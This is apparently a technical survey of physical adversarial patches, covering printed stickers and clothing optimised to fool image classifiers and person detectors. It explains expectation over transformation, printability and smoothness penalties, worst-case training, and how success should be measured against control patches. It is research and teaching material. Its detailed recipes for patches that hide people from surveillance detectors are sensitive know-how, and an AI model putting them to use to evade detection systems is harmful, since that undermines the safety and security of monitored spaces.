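# Physical-world adversarial patches: robustness to transformations, universality and smoothness

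## What is an adversarial patch, and what happens to it between the printer and the model?

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image or scene with colours optimised to make a vision model err. In the physical world it is a printed object, such as a sticker, poster, pair of spectacle frames or shirt. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and an image classifier labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker on the table, the same classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

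Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish digital attacks, which edit pixels after a photograph is taken, from physical attacks, which alter the object before anyone photographs it. The designer of a physical patch therefore controls what comes out of the printer but has no direct control over the pixel values that reach the model.

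### From pixels to scores

An image classifier takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and returns a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training sets the constants in the arithmetic, which are called the model's weights.

An object detector returns locations as well as labels. YOLOv2, a detector that many patch studies attack, reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the input and makes five predictions for each cell (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*). Each prediction consists of a box's position and size, an objectness score (the detector's confidence that the box contains some object) and a score for each class. An input of 640 by 640 pixels thus yields 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 candidate boxes. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN,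 work in two stages, first ranking candidate boxes by objectness and then classifying the contents of the promising ones.

Many candidate boxes overlap any one object, so a detector usually finishes with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and discards the weaker boxes overlapping it. Detectors are hard to fool because, if a patch defeats only the best box, the runner-up takes its place and the detector still finds the person. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that an attacker has to suppress every overlapping candidate, often hundreds or thousands of them, whereas a classifier has a single set of outputs to shift. Their training loss takes every candidate that scores above −1 (a positive score means that a person is present), squares the excess and adds up the squares, so boxes already far below the detection threshold contribute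 nothing. Thys and colleagues use a simpler loss, the single highest score in the image, so each training step in effect targets only the top-scoring box.

### Optimising pixels against a frozen model

A patch attack keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels of the patch, whereas ordinary training changes the weights. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets better. The gradient is a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is *r* ← *r* − α*g*, where *r* is the pattern, *g* is the gradient and α is the step size. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed spectacle frames to fool face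 recognition. They stopped after at most 300 steps because further steps brought little improvement.

Computing that gradient requires the model's weights. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) calls an attacker who has them white-box. A black-box attacker, without them, must either query the model and observe its outputs, or optimise the patch on a substitute model and hope that the effect carries over. The camera is another unknown in physical attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) argues that earlier attacks on person detectors, including black-box ones, assumed a known camera.

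The loss also depends on the attacker's goal. Sharif and colleagues distinguish dodging, where the face may be classified as anyone else, from impersonation, where it must be classified as one chosen person. Dodging only has to lower the wearer's probability, while impersonation has to raise the target's above everyone else's. In their tests with printed frames, dodging succeeded on 80% to 100% of the images, depending on the wearer and the model, and impersonation on 16% to 100%. The same choice arises with detectors. When Thys and colleagues included the class score in the loss, the detector tended to relabel the person, in one case as a teddy bear. Lowering objectness alone hid people better. At a fixed confidence threshold, the detector still found 26% of them, compared with 78% when the loss used only the class score.

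### From faint noise to a visible patch

The first physical experiments altered whole images instead of adding patches. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed every pixel of an image by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so that a person would notice slight noise or nothing. They printed the results on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and fed the photographs to the classifier. Much of the noise survived, although they had done nothing to help it survive.

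How much of an attack survived printing and photography depended on the method. The researchers measured a *destruction rate*, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classified correctly again after they were photographed. An image counted as successful if the model classified it correctly when clean and wrongly under attack. The rate was 12.5% for a crude one-step method at the largest noise level and 72.2% for a refined iterative method aimed at the least likely class. Before printing, the refined method had been stronger, reducing the model's accuracy to 1%, compared with 36% for the crude method. The refined method relied on delicate arrangements of pixel values, which printing and photography disrupted.

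Sharif and colleagues took the opposite approach in the same year. They changed only the pixels on a pair of spectacle frames, about 6.5% of the face image, but did not limit how much those pixels could change. They also included smoothness and printability in the optimisation. Each pair of frames was still designed for one wearer's face at a roughly fixed orientation. In 2017, Brown and colleagues removed that restriction by training one patch over many images, at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that an attacker would not need to know the scene in advance. Their physical evidence is weaker than their digital evidence because it consists of demonstrations with no measured success rate. On a phone app they had not trained against, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

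Thys and colleagues applied the method to person detectors in 2019. Wu and colleagues measured how well such patches work on models that weren't used to train them.

### Following one pixel

Take a single pixel of a finished design, a bright orange one with a dark blue neighbour.

The printer may be unable to produce that orange. Inks cover only part of the range of colours that a screen can show, and printers shift even the colours they can produce. Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned their patterns and found an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about thirteen times the average of 1.7 for the faint whole-face changes they had computed earlier. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) found the same problem. Faint noise computed without accounting for the printer did not survive printing, and the model classified the photographs correctly. When the attack computed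 its loss from the model's predictions on the physical photographs, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. A patch can use much larger colour changes, which is the main reason to use one.

Next, the surface can distort the patch. Stiff paper keeps the orange and blue next to each other, but cloth folds, and a crease can move or hide one of them. Light then brightens or darkens every colour and may tint it. These lighting changes have a fairly small effect, at least on attacks that use faint noise. In simulations by Kurakin and colleagues, changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful attacks for two of three methods and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the successful attacks made with iterative methods.

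Viewing angle squeezes the pattern in one direction. Distance shrinks it in both, and the air itself starts to interfere. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, model the effect as

$$I_d = I\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

where *I* is the object's own colour, *S* the colour of the sky behind it, *d* the distance and β a rate that depends on how hazy the air is. Both pixels drift towards the colour of the sky, and the contrast between them fades.

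The camera mostly loses fine detail. Many cameras have a filter that deliberately blurs the light before it reaches the sensor, because detail finer than the sensor's grid would otherwise appear as false stripes. Each sensor element averages the light that lands on it. It cannot tell colours apart, so it sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes the processing that follows. Software fills in the missing colours from neighbouring elements, so two of every three values in the final image are estimates. It also reduces the number of brightness levels, corrects tone and colour, removes noise, rescales the picture and often compresses it with some loss. Manufacturers implement these steps differently. When Wei and colleagues photographed one earlier patch with six cameras, taking 20 images with each, the patch hid the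 person in none of the images from one camera and in 7 of the 20 from another.

Last, software resizes the frame to the model's input size. Suppose the person is then 100 pixels tall and the patch is a fifth of that height, the proportion Wei and colleagues use. Their 300 by 300 pixel design shrinks to 20 by 20, so each pixel that reaches the model averages 225 pixels of the original. The orange and blue blend into a dull color, and only the coarse layout of the pattern remains.

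It is not quite settled which step damages a patch most. The 2024 study of faint noise attributes most of the damage to the printer. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the camera, based on a test with "paper dolls", printed photographs of people that they dressed in small printed patches. The dolls fooled the detector only slightly more often than full-size posters did, and much less often than digitally pasted patches. But the dolls were printed too, so this conclusion depends on the researchers' judgement that the printouts were faithful. Both findings may well be right, since an ink error large enough to hide faint noise could leave a high-contrast patch nearly intact until the camera blurs it.

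### What the chain demands of a patch

Each of these losses corresponds to something that designers build into the optimisation. Light, angle and distance vary from one photograph to the next, so the designer trains on the average result over random changes of that kind, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The surroundings vary too, and averaging over many training images as well gives a universal patch, one fixed pattern for many scenes. Lens and sensor erase sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and a total variation (TV) penalty discourages the optimiser from relying on them. For the printer's limits there is a non-printability score (NPS), which penalises colours far from those that the inks can produce. Put together, the problem looks like this:

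$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(R_t(x,P))\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(P) + \alpha\,\mathrm{NPS}(P)$$

Here *P* is the patch, *x* is a training image and *t* is a random transformation. The rendering function *R* transforms the patch and places it in the image. *R* must be differentiable so that gradients can be backpropagated to the patch. The loss *L* is higher when the attack is less effective against the model, and α and β weight the penalties.

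Sharif and colleagues used a version of this recipe in 2016, with photographs of one face instead of varied scenes. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) still minimises the sum of the highest objectness score, NPS and TV. Only the objectness score involves the model. NPS and TV depend on the patch alone, so any contribution they make to the attack is indirect. Consistent with this, *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested fixed patches in reconstructed 3D scenes and found that EOT widened the range of views from which a patch worked, while NPS and TV mainly affected printability and smoothness.

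### Measuring success, and what a grey square can do

The two most common measures of a patch's strength are average precision (AP) and attack success rate. AP summarises a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds, combining the share of its boxes that are correct with the share of real objects it finds. A lower AP under attack means a stronger patch. Attack success rate is the share of images or frames in which the attack achieves its stated goal. It is easier to interpret than AP, but it depends on a chosen threshold and on what counts as success. Wu and colleagues count a full success only when no box appears on the person, and a partial success when a box covers less than half of the person. Wei and colleagues calculate the rate as the share of previously correct detections that disappear.

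AP and success rate can rank patches differently. In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, an earlier patch called T-SEA cut AP to 21.2% and their own patch cut it only to 37.7%, so T-SEA looks stronger. But their own patch had the higher success rate, 54.4% compared with 44.5%. They attribute this to T-SEA making the detector draw several boxes on one person. The extra boxes count as errors and lower AP even though the detector has found the person.

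Neither number means much without a control patch, a non-adversarial pattern of the same size in the same place. Any patch covers part of the object, and covering a person's torso makes the person harder to detect whatever the pattern. The tests by Wu and colleagues show how large this effect can be:

| Patch on the person | AP of YOLOv2 (%) | AP of a Faster R-CNN model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 78.7 |
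| Random noise | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 45.9 |
| Patch trained on that detector | 10.7 | 24.5 |

The grey square accounts for about 30% of the total drop on YOLOv2 and about 60% on the Faster R-CNN model. Reporting only the first and last rows would attribute the whole drop to the pattern. Grey also did more harm than noise on both detectors, so using noise as the only control makes a patch look more effective than it is. Thys and colleagues relied on noise, and their detector found 87% of people with noise and 26% with their best patch. The choice of control can't account for the whole gap, but it probably inflates it somewhat.

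Controls matter even more for claims that a patch works on objects it was never trained to hide. Wu and colleagues put a patch trained to hide people on 20 kinds of object. It reduced average precision for aeroplanes from 77.5% to 2.0%, but a plain grey patch reduced it to 3.0%.

As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a photograph of a real toaster. It did poorly compared with the patch, so a picture of the target class is not enough to produce the patch's effect. Wu and colleagues held their best patch upside down in front of the camera, and most of its effect went away even though the colours, shapes and covered area stayed the same.

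## How is a patch trained to survive changes of angle, distance and light?

A patch that works upright can fail upside down, as Wu and colleagues' patch did. Training on a single view makes such failures likely, because the patch can depend on details that hold only in that view. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the loss over many random views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method.

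### A patch of two pixels

Suppose a patch has only two pixels, with values $p_1$ and $p_2$ between 0 and 1, and a detector gives the person wearing it the score $0.6p_1 - 1.0p_2$. The attacker wants a low score. In half of all views the patch is upside down, which swaps the pixels and changes the score to $0.6p_2 - 1.0p_1$.

| Patch $(p_1, p_2)$ | Score upright | Score swapped | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
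| (0, 1) | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| (1, 1) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Training on upright views alone leads to (0, 1), a patch that is very strong upright but makes the person easier to detect when swapped. Averaged over both views, the score is $-0.2p_1 - 0.2p_2$, which is lowest at (1, 1). This more robust patch has less than half the peak strength of (0, 1) but twice its average effect.

A better average score doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, though. If the detector misses the person only when the score is below −0.5, the specialist succeeds in half of the views and the robust patch in none.

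### The objective and its gradient

For a single scene $x$, the EOT objective is

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(R_t(x,P))\big],$$

where $T$ is a distribution of transformations that the designer chooses. One draw $t$ fixes everything about a view at once: the angle, the size, the brightness and so on. A universal patch needs a further average over scenes.

Athalye and colleagues were altering the surface of an existing object and wanted it to look much the same, so their objective has a second term that penalises visible change. They measure this change in the transformed image that the classifier receives, using a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive. An ordinary patch doesn't have to resemble anything, so its designer can drop this term.

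Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, because it covers infinitely many views. But gradient descent needs only the gradient, and here a simple identity helps, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use to attack classifiers that randomly transform their inputs:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[\nabla L].$$

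The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the condition for this, which is that the function be sufficiently smooth, and counts neural networks as smooth enough. So the designer can draw $N$ random transformations, compute one gradient for each, and use their mean:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_P\, L(R_{t_i}(x,P)).$$

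After each update, the designer clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and draws new transformations. The gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy, and halving the noise takes four times as many independent samples. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (0.6, −1.0) for an upright view and (−1.0, 0.6) for a swapped one, so a step based on either view alone moves one pixel the wrong way. The mean of the two gradients is (−0.2, −0.2). Since descent moves against the gradient, a step based on the mean raises both pixels towards 1.

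For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 views. Computing new poses took a lot of computation, so each step reused up to 80% of the previous batch and added at least 8 new poses. Without new poses, the optimiser can fit a small fixed set of views and produce a texture that fails in others. *DAP* (2023), which describes a patch for hiding people, calls EOT essentially a form of data augmentation. Both methods vary the training images so that the result works on new ones, but EOT adjusts the patch's pixels instead of the model's weights.

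### Rendering as a linear map

The rendering function has to be differentiable. A 3D renderer looks like an obstacle, but Athalye and colleagues point out that a simple one has a very plain form once the pose and all other parameters are fixed. Each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of pixels from the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. They write this as $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the surface pattern. In the notation used above, with $x$ as the scene, it becomes

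$$R_t(x,P) = M_t P + b_t(x).$$

The matrix $M_t$ records where each patch pixel lands and with what weight, and $b_t$ holds the background. Turning the two-pixel patch over gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Shrinking a two-pixel patch to a single pixel gives $M = (0.5 \;\; 0.5)$, which averages the two pixels. Doubling the brightness of the patch doubles $M$, and adding uniform glare changes only $b$. If part of the patch faces away from the camera, that part's columns in $M$ are zero, so it gets no gradient from that view.

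On the backward pass, the program multiplies the gradient at the picture pixels by the transpose of $M$. This passes each picture pixel's gradient back to the patch pixels that produced it, with the same weights as in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to output the surface point shown at each screen pixel, and used this to calculate $M$ and $b$ for every new pose.

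Some rendering software blocks the gradients needed to optimise a patch. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond the Patch*, where they attacked a simulated robot arm with a camera on its wrist, using a patterned bottle meant to lure the arm away from its target. They rendered the bottle separately with a differentiable renderer and pasted it into the simulator's image of the rest of the scene, which needs no gradient because the attacker can't change it. Optimising one pattern took 10,000 steps and about five hours on a single graphics card.

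Rounding is another obstacle because a camera stores brightness in whole steps. A tiny change in a patch pixel usually doesn't change the stored value, so the derivative is zero. The usual workaround, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains, is to round on the forward pass and compute the gradient as if no rounding had happened. This approximate gradient gives the optimiser a direction to follow.

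### Which transformations, and how wide a range

Most designers choose from the same few families of transformations. Rotation simulates a tilted patch or camera, scaling simulates changes in distance, and shear or a perspective warp simulates an oblique view. Brightness and contrast changes simulate lighting, and random noise simulates sensor noise. The ranges differ a good deal across the four works compared here: the experiment on flat images by Athalye and colleagues, *DAP*, *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks traffic-sign recognition, and *Vision Transformers* (2025), which tests patches on that type of network. A dash means that the work lists no such transformation.

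| Transformation | Athalye and colleagues | *The Outline of Deception* | *Vision Transformers* | *DAP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±22.5° | ±15° | ±20° | ±20° |
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| Shear or affine warp | – | – | ±0.7 | 0.7 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | × 0.8 to 1.2 | ±0.1 | – |
| Contrast | – | × 0.9 to 1.1 | × 0.8 to 1.2 | – |
| Noise | up to 0.1 | – | 0.1 | ±0.1 |

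The scale row matters most for claims about distance. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so with a scale range of 0.9 to 1.1, the farthest view is only about 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. With a range of 0.25 to 1.25, it is five times as far away. Patches trained with either range count as "trained with EOT", so readers can tell very little about robustness from that label without the ranges.

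For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues used much wider ranges. They allowed any rotation, multiplied brightness by 0.5 to 2, and separately multiplied the red, green and blue values by 0.7 to 1.3. The colour changes accounted for printer errors, which varied from one print to the next. They therefore treated printing error as another random transformation instead of adding a penalty such as NPS.

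The usual transformations don't cover folds in cloth, because a fold moves neighbouring points by different amounts and no single rotation or shear can reproduce it. The rendering can still be linear for any one arrangement of folds, with zero columns in $M$ for the pixels hidden in a crease, but realistic folds are hard to generate at random. *DAP* counts moving subjects among the distortions a patch must withstand, and adds a second block of transformations to the EOT block.

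In their reconstructed scenes, Yuan and Zhang also compared otherwise identical patches trained with different families of EOT transformations, all meant to make a classifier report a chosen class. Patches trained without EOT had almost no effect away from the training view. When the viewing angle varied, patches trained only on geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, translation and scale) did about as well as those trained on the full set. Patches trained only on blur, noise and JPEG compression had little effect in most conditions, as did patches trained only on lower camera resolution and coarser brightness levels.

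This can be reconciled with the finding by Kurakin and colleagues that blur and compression destroy many attacks, because they photographed flat printouts nearly head-on and corrected the perspective afterwards, which left little geometric variation to disrupt the attacks. When the camera moves freely, geometric changes probably defeat a patch trained only for blur before blur matters. Yuan and Zhang also found that training on the full set of transformations worked over a wider range of distances than training on geometry alone, so the other families of transformations seem to help.

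### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on the widely used image classifier Inception-v3. They chose target classes at random and measured adversariality, the share of views that the classifier assigned to the target class.

| Test | Cases | Views of each | Adversariality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 1,000 | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% (mean) |
| Simulated 3D objects | 200 | 100 random poses | 83.4% (mean) |
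| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | 100 photographs | 82% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | 100 photographs | 59% |

The 200 simulated cases paired each of 10 shapes with 20 target classes. Their results varied more than those for flat images, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points compared with 4.4, and had a long tail of weak cases.

The classifier recognised the turtle in only 2 of the 100 photographs and the baseball in 10. In the remaining photographs it gave some other wrong answer, often one close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. It recognised unaltered control prints of both objects every time, so neither the printing nor the camera angles can explain the errors.

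These results established that one fixed physical pattern can fool a classifier from most sides, but they are less informative about how often it will. The experiment used only two printed objects, and the photographers chose the viewpoints by walking around them, so 82% and 59% are not estimates for a defined range of views. The experiment also reports no matching objects made without EOT, so it can't show how much of the effect came from EOT. Yuan and Zhang later made that comparison for patches. Unlike a patch, the pattern on the turtle covered its whole surface, with changes small enough that people still saw a turtle.

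Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, though they present this only qualitatively and give no curve. Making an image robust to rotations of up to 30° takes less change than making it robust to rotation, translation and rescaling together. Three-dimensional objects need more change than flat images. The average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the simulated objects than for the images, but the two sets differ in more than their transformations, so this ratio does not measure how much extra change robustness requires.

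Robustness also has a logical limit, because no pattern can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. Designers already use the full range of colours, so they can gain robustness only by making the patch larger or accepting a weaker effect in each view. Past some point, training on a wider range of transformations can make the patch worse.

EOT also doesn't guarantee that a patch will work in views outside the chosen distribution. Athalye and colleagues call their model of rendering and photography a crude approximation, though it was good enough for their objects. Brown and colleagues included a sticker in their paper for readers to try, and advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

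### Failures behind a good average

If only 30% of views are swapped in the two-pixel example, the specialist (0, 1) has a mean score of 0.7 × (−1.0) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.52, which is lower than the −0.4 of (1, 1). Minimising the average therefore selects a patch that backfires in three views out of ten. EOT is working as designed, because a large enough gain in common views can outweigh any failure in rare ones.

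The choice of loss affects how easily a patch can score well on average while failing in some views. Athalye and colleagues use the logarithm of the target's probability, which penalises complete failure heavily. A patch that gives the target class a probability of 0.99 in nine views and 0.001 in the tenth has an average logarithmic loss of 0.70, about the same as a patch that gives it 0.5 in all ten. If the loss is a plain probability or a detector's confidence, one bad view can add at most 1 to the sum, and the first patch scores far better than the second.

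The photographs that Yuan and Zhang took of printed patches show the same thing in practice. They attached patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 pictures of each. The classifier reported the attacker's chosen class in 45.26% of all pictures, but the rate depended heavily on where the camera stood:

| Distance | Under 15° from head-on | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
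|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | – |

The patches almost never worked up close at a steep angle, but at 1 to 3 metres the steep views had the highest success rate in the table. A flat patch seen from 60° to one side appears only half as wide, which could explain the failures up close but not the success at 1 to 3 metres. Yuan and Zhang don't explain the difference. The groups may contain different mixtures of objects and camera positions, in which case the table doesn't isolate the effect of angle. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that patches on cut-out figures generally became less effective towards extreme angles, as would be expected, but sometimes still worked there.

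A rendering function can hide the same failures during training. Yuan and Zhang also simulated each photograph in the usual way, by warping the flat patch and pasting it into the picture. Averaged over all views, the simulation predicted a success rate of 51.72%, fairly close to the real 45.26%. For close, steep views it predicted 59.85%, but the real rate was 0.19%. If EOT uses a rendering function with that error, the training objective counts successes in views where the printed patch almost never works.

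### Training for the worst view

An attacker who cares about every view could minimise the largest loss instead of the average:

$$\min_{P}\; \max_{t}\; L(R_t(x,P)).$$

In the two-pixel example, this selects (1, 1) however rare the swapped views are, because its worst score is −0.4 and the specialist's is +0.6. But taken literally, the objective breaks down if even one view shows the patch edge-on and invisible, because the score there is 0 whatever the pixels are. The worst score is then 0 for both (1, 1) and a blank patch (0, 0), so the objective ranks them equally, although (1, 1) hides the person in most views and the blank patch does nothing. Workable methods therefore put more emphasis on hard views while still training on the rest.

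Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, do this with adjustable weights. They give each of $K$ kinds of transformation a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and solve

$$\min_{P}\; \max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i(P) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2.$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss under transformation $i$. A very large γ makes the weights equal, which is ordinary EOT, and a γ near zero puts all the weight on the kind of transformation under which the attack does worst. The algorithm alternates single steps of improving the attack and moving weight towards the transformations under which the attack still fails.

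The test used small digital images with faint noise over the whole picture, and six versions of each image: the original, two flips, a brightness change, a gamma correction and a crop. On one model, the average success rate rose only slightly, from 85.05% to 85.65%. The share of images that fooled the model in all six versions rose from 55.88% to 60.03%. The attack became slightly weaker on the original images and stronger on horizontally flipped ones, which had been among the hardest to attack. Three other models showed the same pattern.

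Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, search for the transformations that most weaken their attack. They reshape objects to fool classifiers that read 3D scans, and at each stage they look for a varied set of harmful transformations, because a search for the single worst one can easily get stuck. Under simulated rotations, their method beat EOT by 6 to 10 percentage points on three classifiers. When they 3D-printed and scanned 50 objects made with each method, the success rate was 80.12% for their method and 72.36% for EOT.

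A cheaper approach changes only how often each view comes up in training. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, design camouflage for vehicles and noticed that three earlier EOT-based designs failed in similar regions of viewing angle. They divide the possible views into bins by angle, distance and lighting, and keep a running average $s_i$ of the loss in each bin. They then sample bin $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. At τ = 1, the value they use, a bin with a score one unit higher comes up about 2.7 times as often. If the scores matched the current losses exactly, this would amount to minimising

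$$\tau \log \sum_i e^{L_i/\tau},$$

a smooth stand-in for the maximum that approaches it as τ shrinks. Running averages lag behind the current losses, so in practice the match is approximate. In simulation, adding this sampling to an otherwise identical method reduced the mean AP over six detectors from 9.7% to 6.8%.

The averages improved too, which is a little odd, because no other method could beat EOT on average loss if EOT found the patch that minimises it. Part of the explanation may be that success rate and AP are not the loss that EOT minimises. Lou and colleagues also suggest that gradients from easy views dominate early training, so the optimiser converges before it has made progress on the hard ones. If they are right, some of the gain comes from better optimisation rather than a different objective.

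Lee and colleagues address a related conflict without a worst-case objective. Training on all distances at once can require incompatible changes to the pattern, because distant views show only its coarse layout while close views also show its fine detail. Their method still samples views at random, but it starts with mostly distant ones and gradually shifts towards close ones, so that the coarse layout forms first.

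None of the three comparisons between average and worst-case training used a flat printed patch. Only Miao and colleagues made the comparison physically, using solid objects and 3D scanners. Lou and colleagues photographed a camouflaged toy car, but they compared their complete method with rival methods, so the photographs don't isolate the effect of the change in sampling. Worst-case training could plausibly help patches, but this is still mostly untested.

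## When does training for more varied conditions weaken a patch?

More augmentation can fail to strengthen a physical patch if the sampled conditions don't match the real ones, or if gradient descent doesn't find the best patch for the sampled conditions.

Let $T$ be the sampled conditions and $D$ the conditions in front of the camera, and write $J_D(P)$ for the average loss of a patch $P$ over $D$. Let $P_D$ and $P_T$ be the best possible patches for $D$ and $T$, and $\hat P$ the patch that training on $T$ actually produces. Then

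$$J_D(\hat P) = J_D(P_D) + \big[J_D(P_T) - J_D(P_D)\big] + \big[J_D(\hat P) - J_D(P_T)\big].$$

The term $J_D(P_D)$ is the best result any single pattern can achieve, and it tends to get worse as $D$ widens and different views require incompatible patterns. The bracket with $P_T$ and $P_D$ measures how much mismatch weakens the patch, including any strength lost to handling views that never occur. The bracket with $\hat P$ and $P_T$ mostly reflects unfinished optimisation, which is more likely when gradients differ a lot between samples.

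Comparing a patch trained with an augmentation to one trained without it, in a test that applies the augmentation, helps to tell these causes apart. If the patch trained with the augmentation does worse, neither mismatch nor an overly wide range can explain the result, because $P_T$ is by definition the best patch for $T$. Either the optimisation failed to find $P_T$, or the test measures something other than the training loss.

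### When the sampled conditions are the wrong ones

In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tried to reproduce physical conditions digitally and measured how far the results differed. They put a printed patch meant to suppress all of YOLOv3's detections in a fixed indoor scene of household objects and changed one condition at a time. For geometric changes, the photographs and the digital copies gave fairly similar results. In both, the patch tolerated tilts of up to about 40° but failed when turned more than 20° in its own plane.

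In the lighting tests, digital brightening never weakened the patch, but the printed patch stopped working once the photographs were overexposed and bright colours clipped. The researchers had set the exposure manually, so a camera that adjusts exposure automatically might avoid this failure.

For coloured light, they trained a small neural network to find the digital colour change that best matched the photographs. In one matched pair, the detector's mean average precision (mAP, AP averaged over object classes) was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the digital one. This gap is the source of the study's "up to" 64% discrepancy, so that figure describes one lighting condition, not a typical loss of strength. A possible physical reason is that a digital hue shift changes all colours together and keeps them distinct, whereas under a blue lamp red ink has almost no red light to reflect and looks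 nearly black. Sampling more hue shifts during training would not prepare a patch for this effect.

Designers also seem to copy their ranges from earlier work instead of measuring them. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained patches to hide cars from cameras 40 to 60 metres above. They varied rotation, brightness, contrast and noise over the same ranges that *DAP* later used for a T-shirt filmed from about three metres. *Vision Transformers* uses nearly identical ranges. Measurements of such different situations would be unlikely to match so closely.

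In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) trained patches against an image classifier for 100 target classes, restricting the range of sizes, angles or positions, and then tested each patch on 512 images over the full range. Size mattered most, and success dropped sharply once the patch was narrower than about 30% of the image, partly because a small patch has less influence however it is trained. Position mattered little, and patches trained at random positions worked almost anywhere.

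Patches trained at large sizes kept more of their effect when shown small than patches trained at small sizes kept when shown large. Fendley and colleagues suggest that training at a large size makes each pixel less important, so the pattern still works when shrunk. Patches trained small are probably weak up close because training on shrunken views barely adjusts the fine detail that a close camera shows.

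### When one pattern has to serve too many views

Fendley and colleagues found that training a patch over a wider range of rotations lowered its peak success but raised its average success over all angles. They suggest that regions of the patch compete at particular angles, and that training over many angles forces a trade-off between them.

*Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) repeated the experiment with simulated 3D poses and 15 target classes, grouped by how easily a patch could make the classifier report them. The table shows the patches' average success rate when tested across 360° of in-plane rotation.

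| Rotation in training | Easy targets | Medium targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| ±45° | 49% | 35% | 4% |
| ±90° | 65% | 50% | 2% |
| ±180° | 81% | 49% | 2% |

For easy targets, each widening of the training range of angles helped. For medium targets, widening stopped helping at ±90°. For hard targets, the average was already tiny and may have fallen beyond ±45°. The range seems to become too wide sooner for patches that start out weak.

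Lennon and colleagues and the earlier study both found that training for more varied conditions lowered a patch's peak success and raised its average, although Lennon and colleagues present their findings as a contrast. With medium targets, patches trained without rotation succeeded nearly every time when upright but failed as soon as they were turned. Patches trained on all rotations succeeded 40% to 80% of the time at every angle. Training without rotation is therefore better for a patch fixed upright on a wall, while training on all rotations is better for a sticker dropped on a table, where it could land at any angle. A test that photographs both patches upright will make training on all rotations look harmful.

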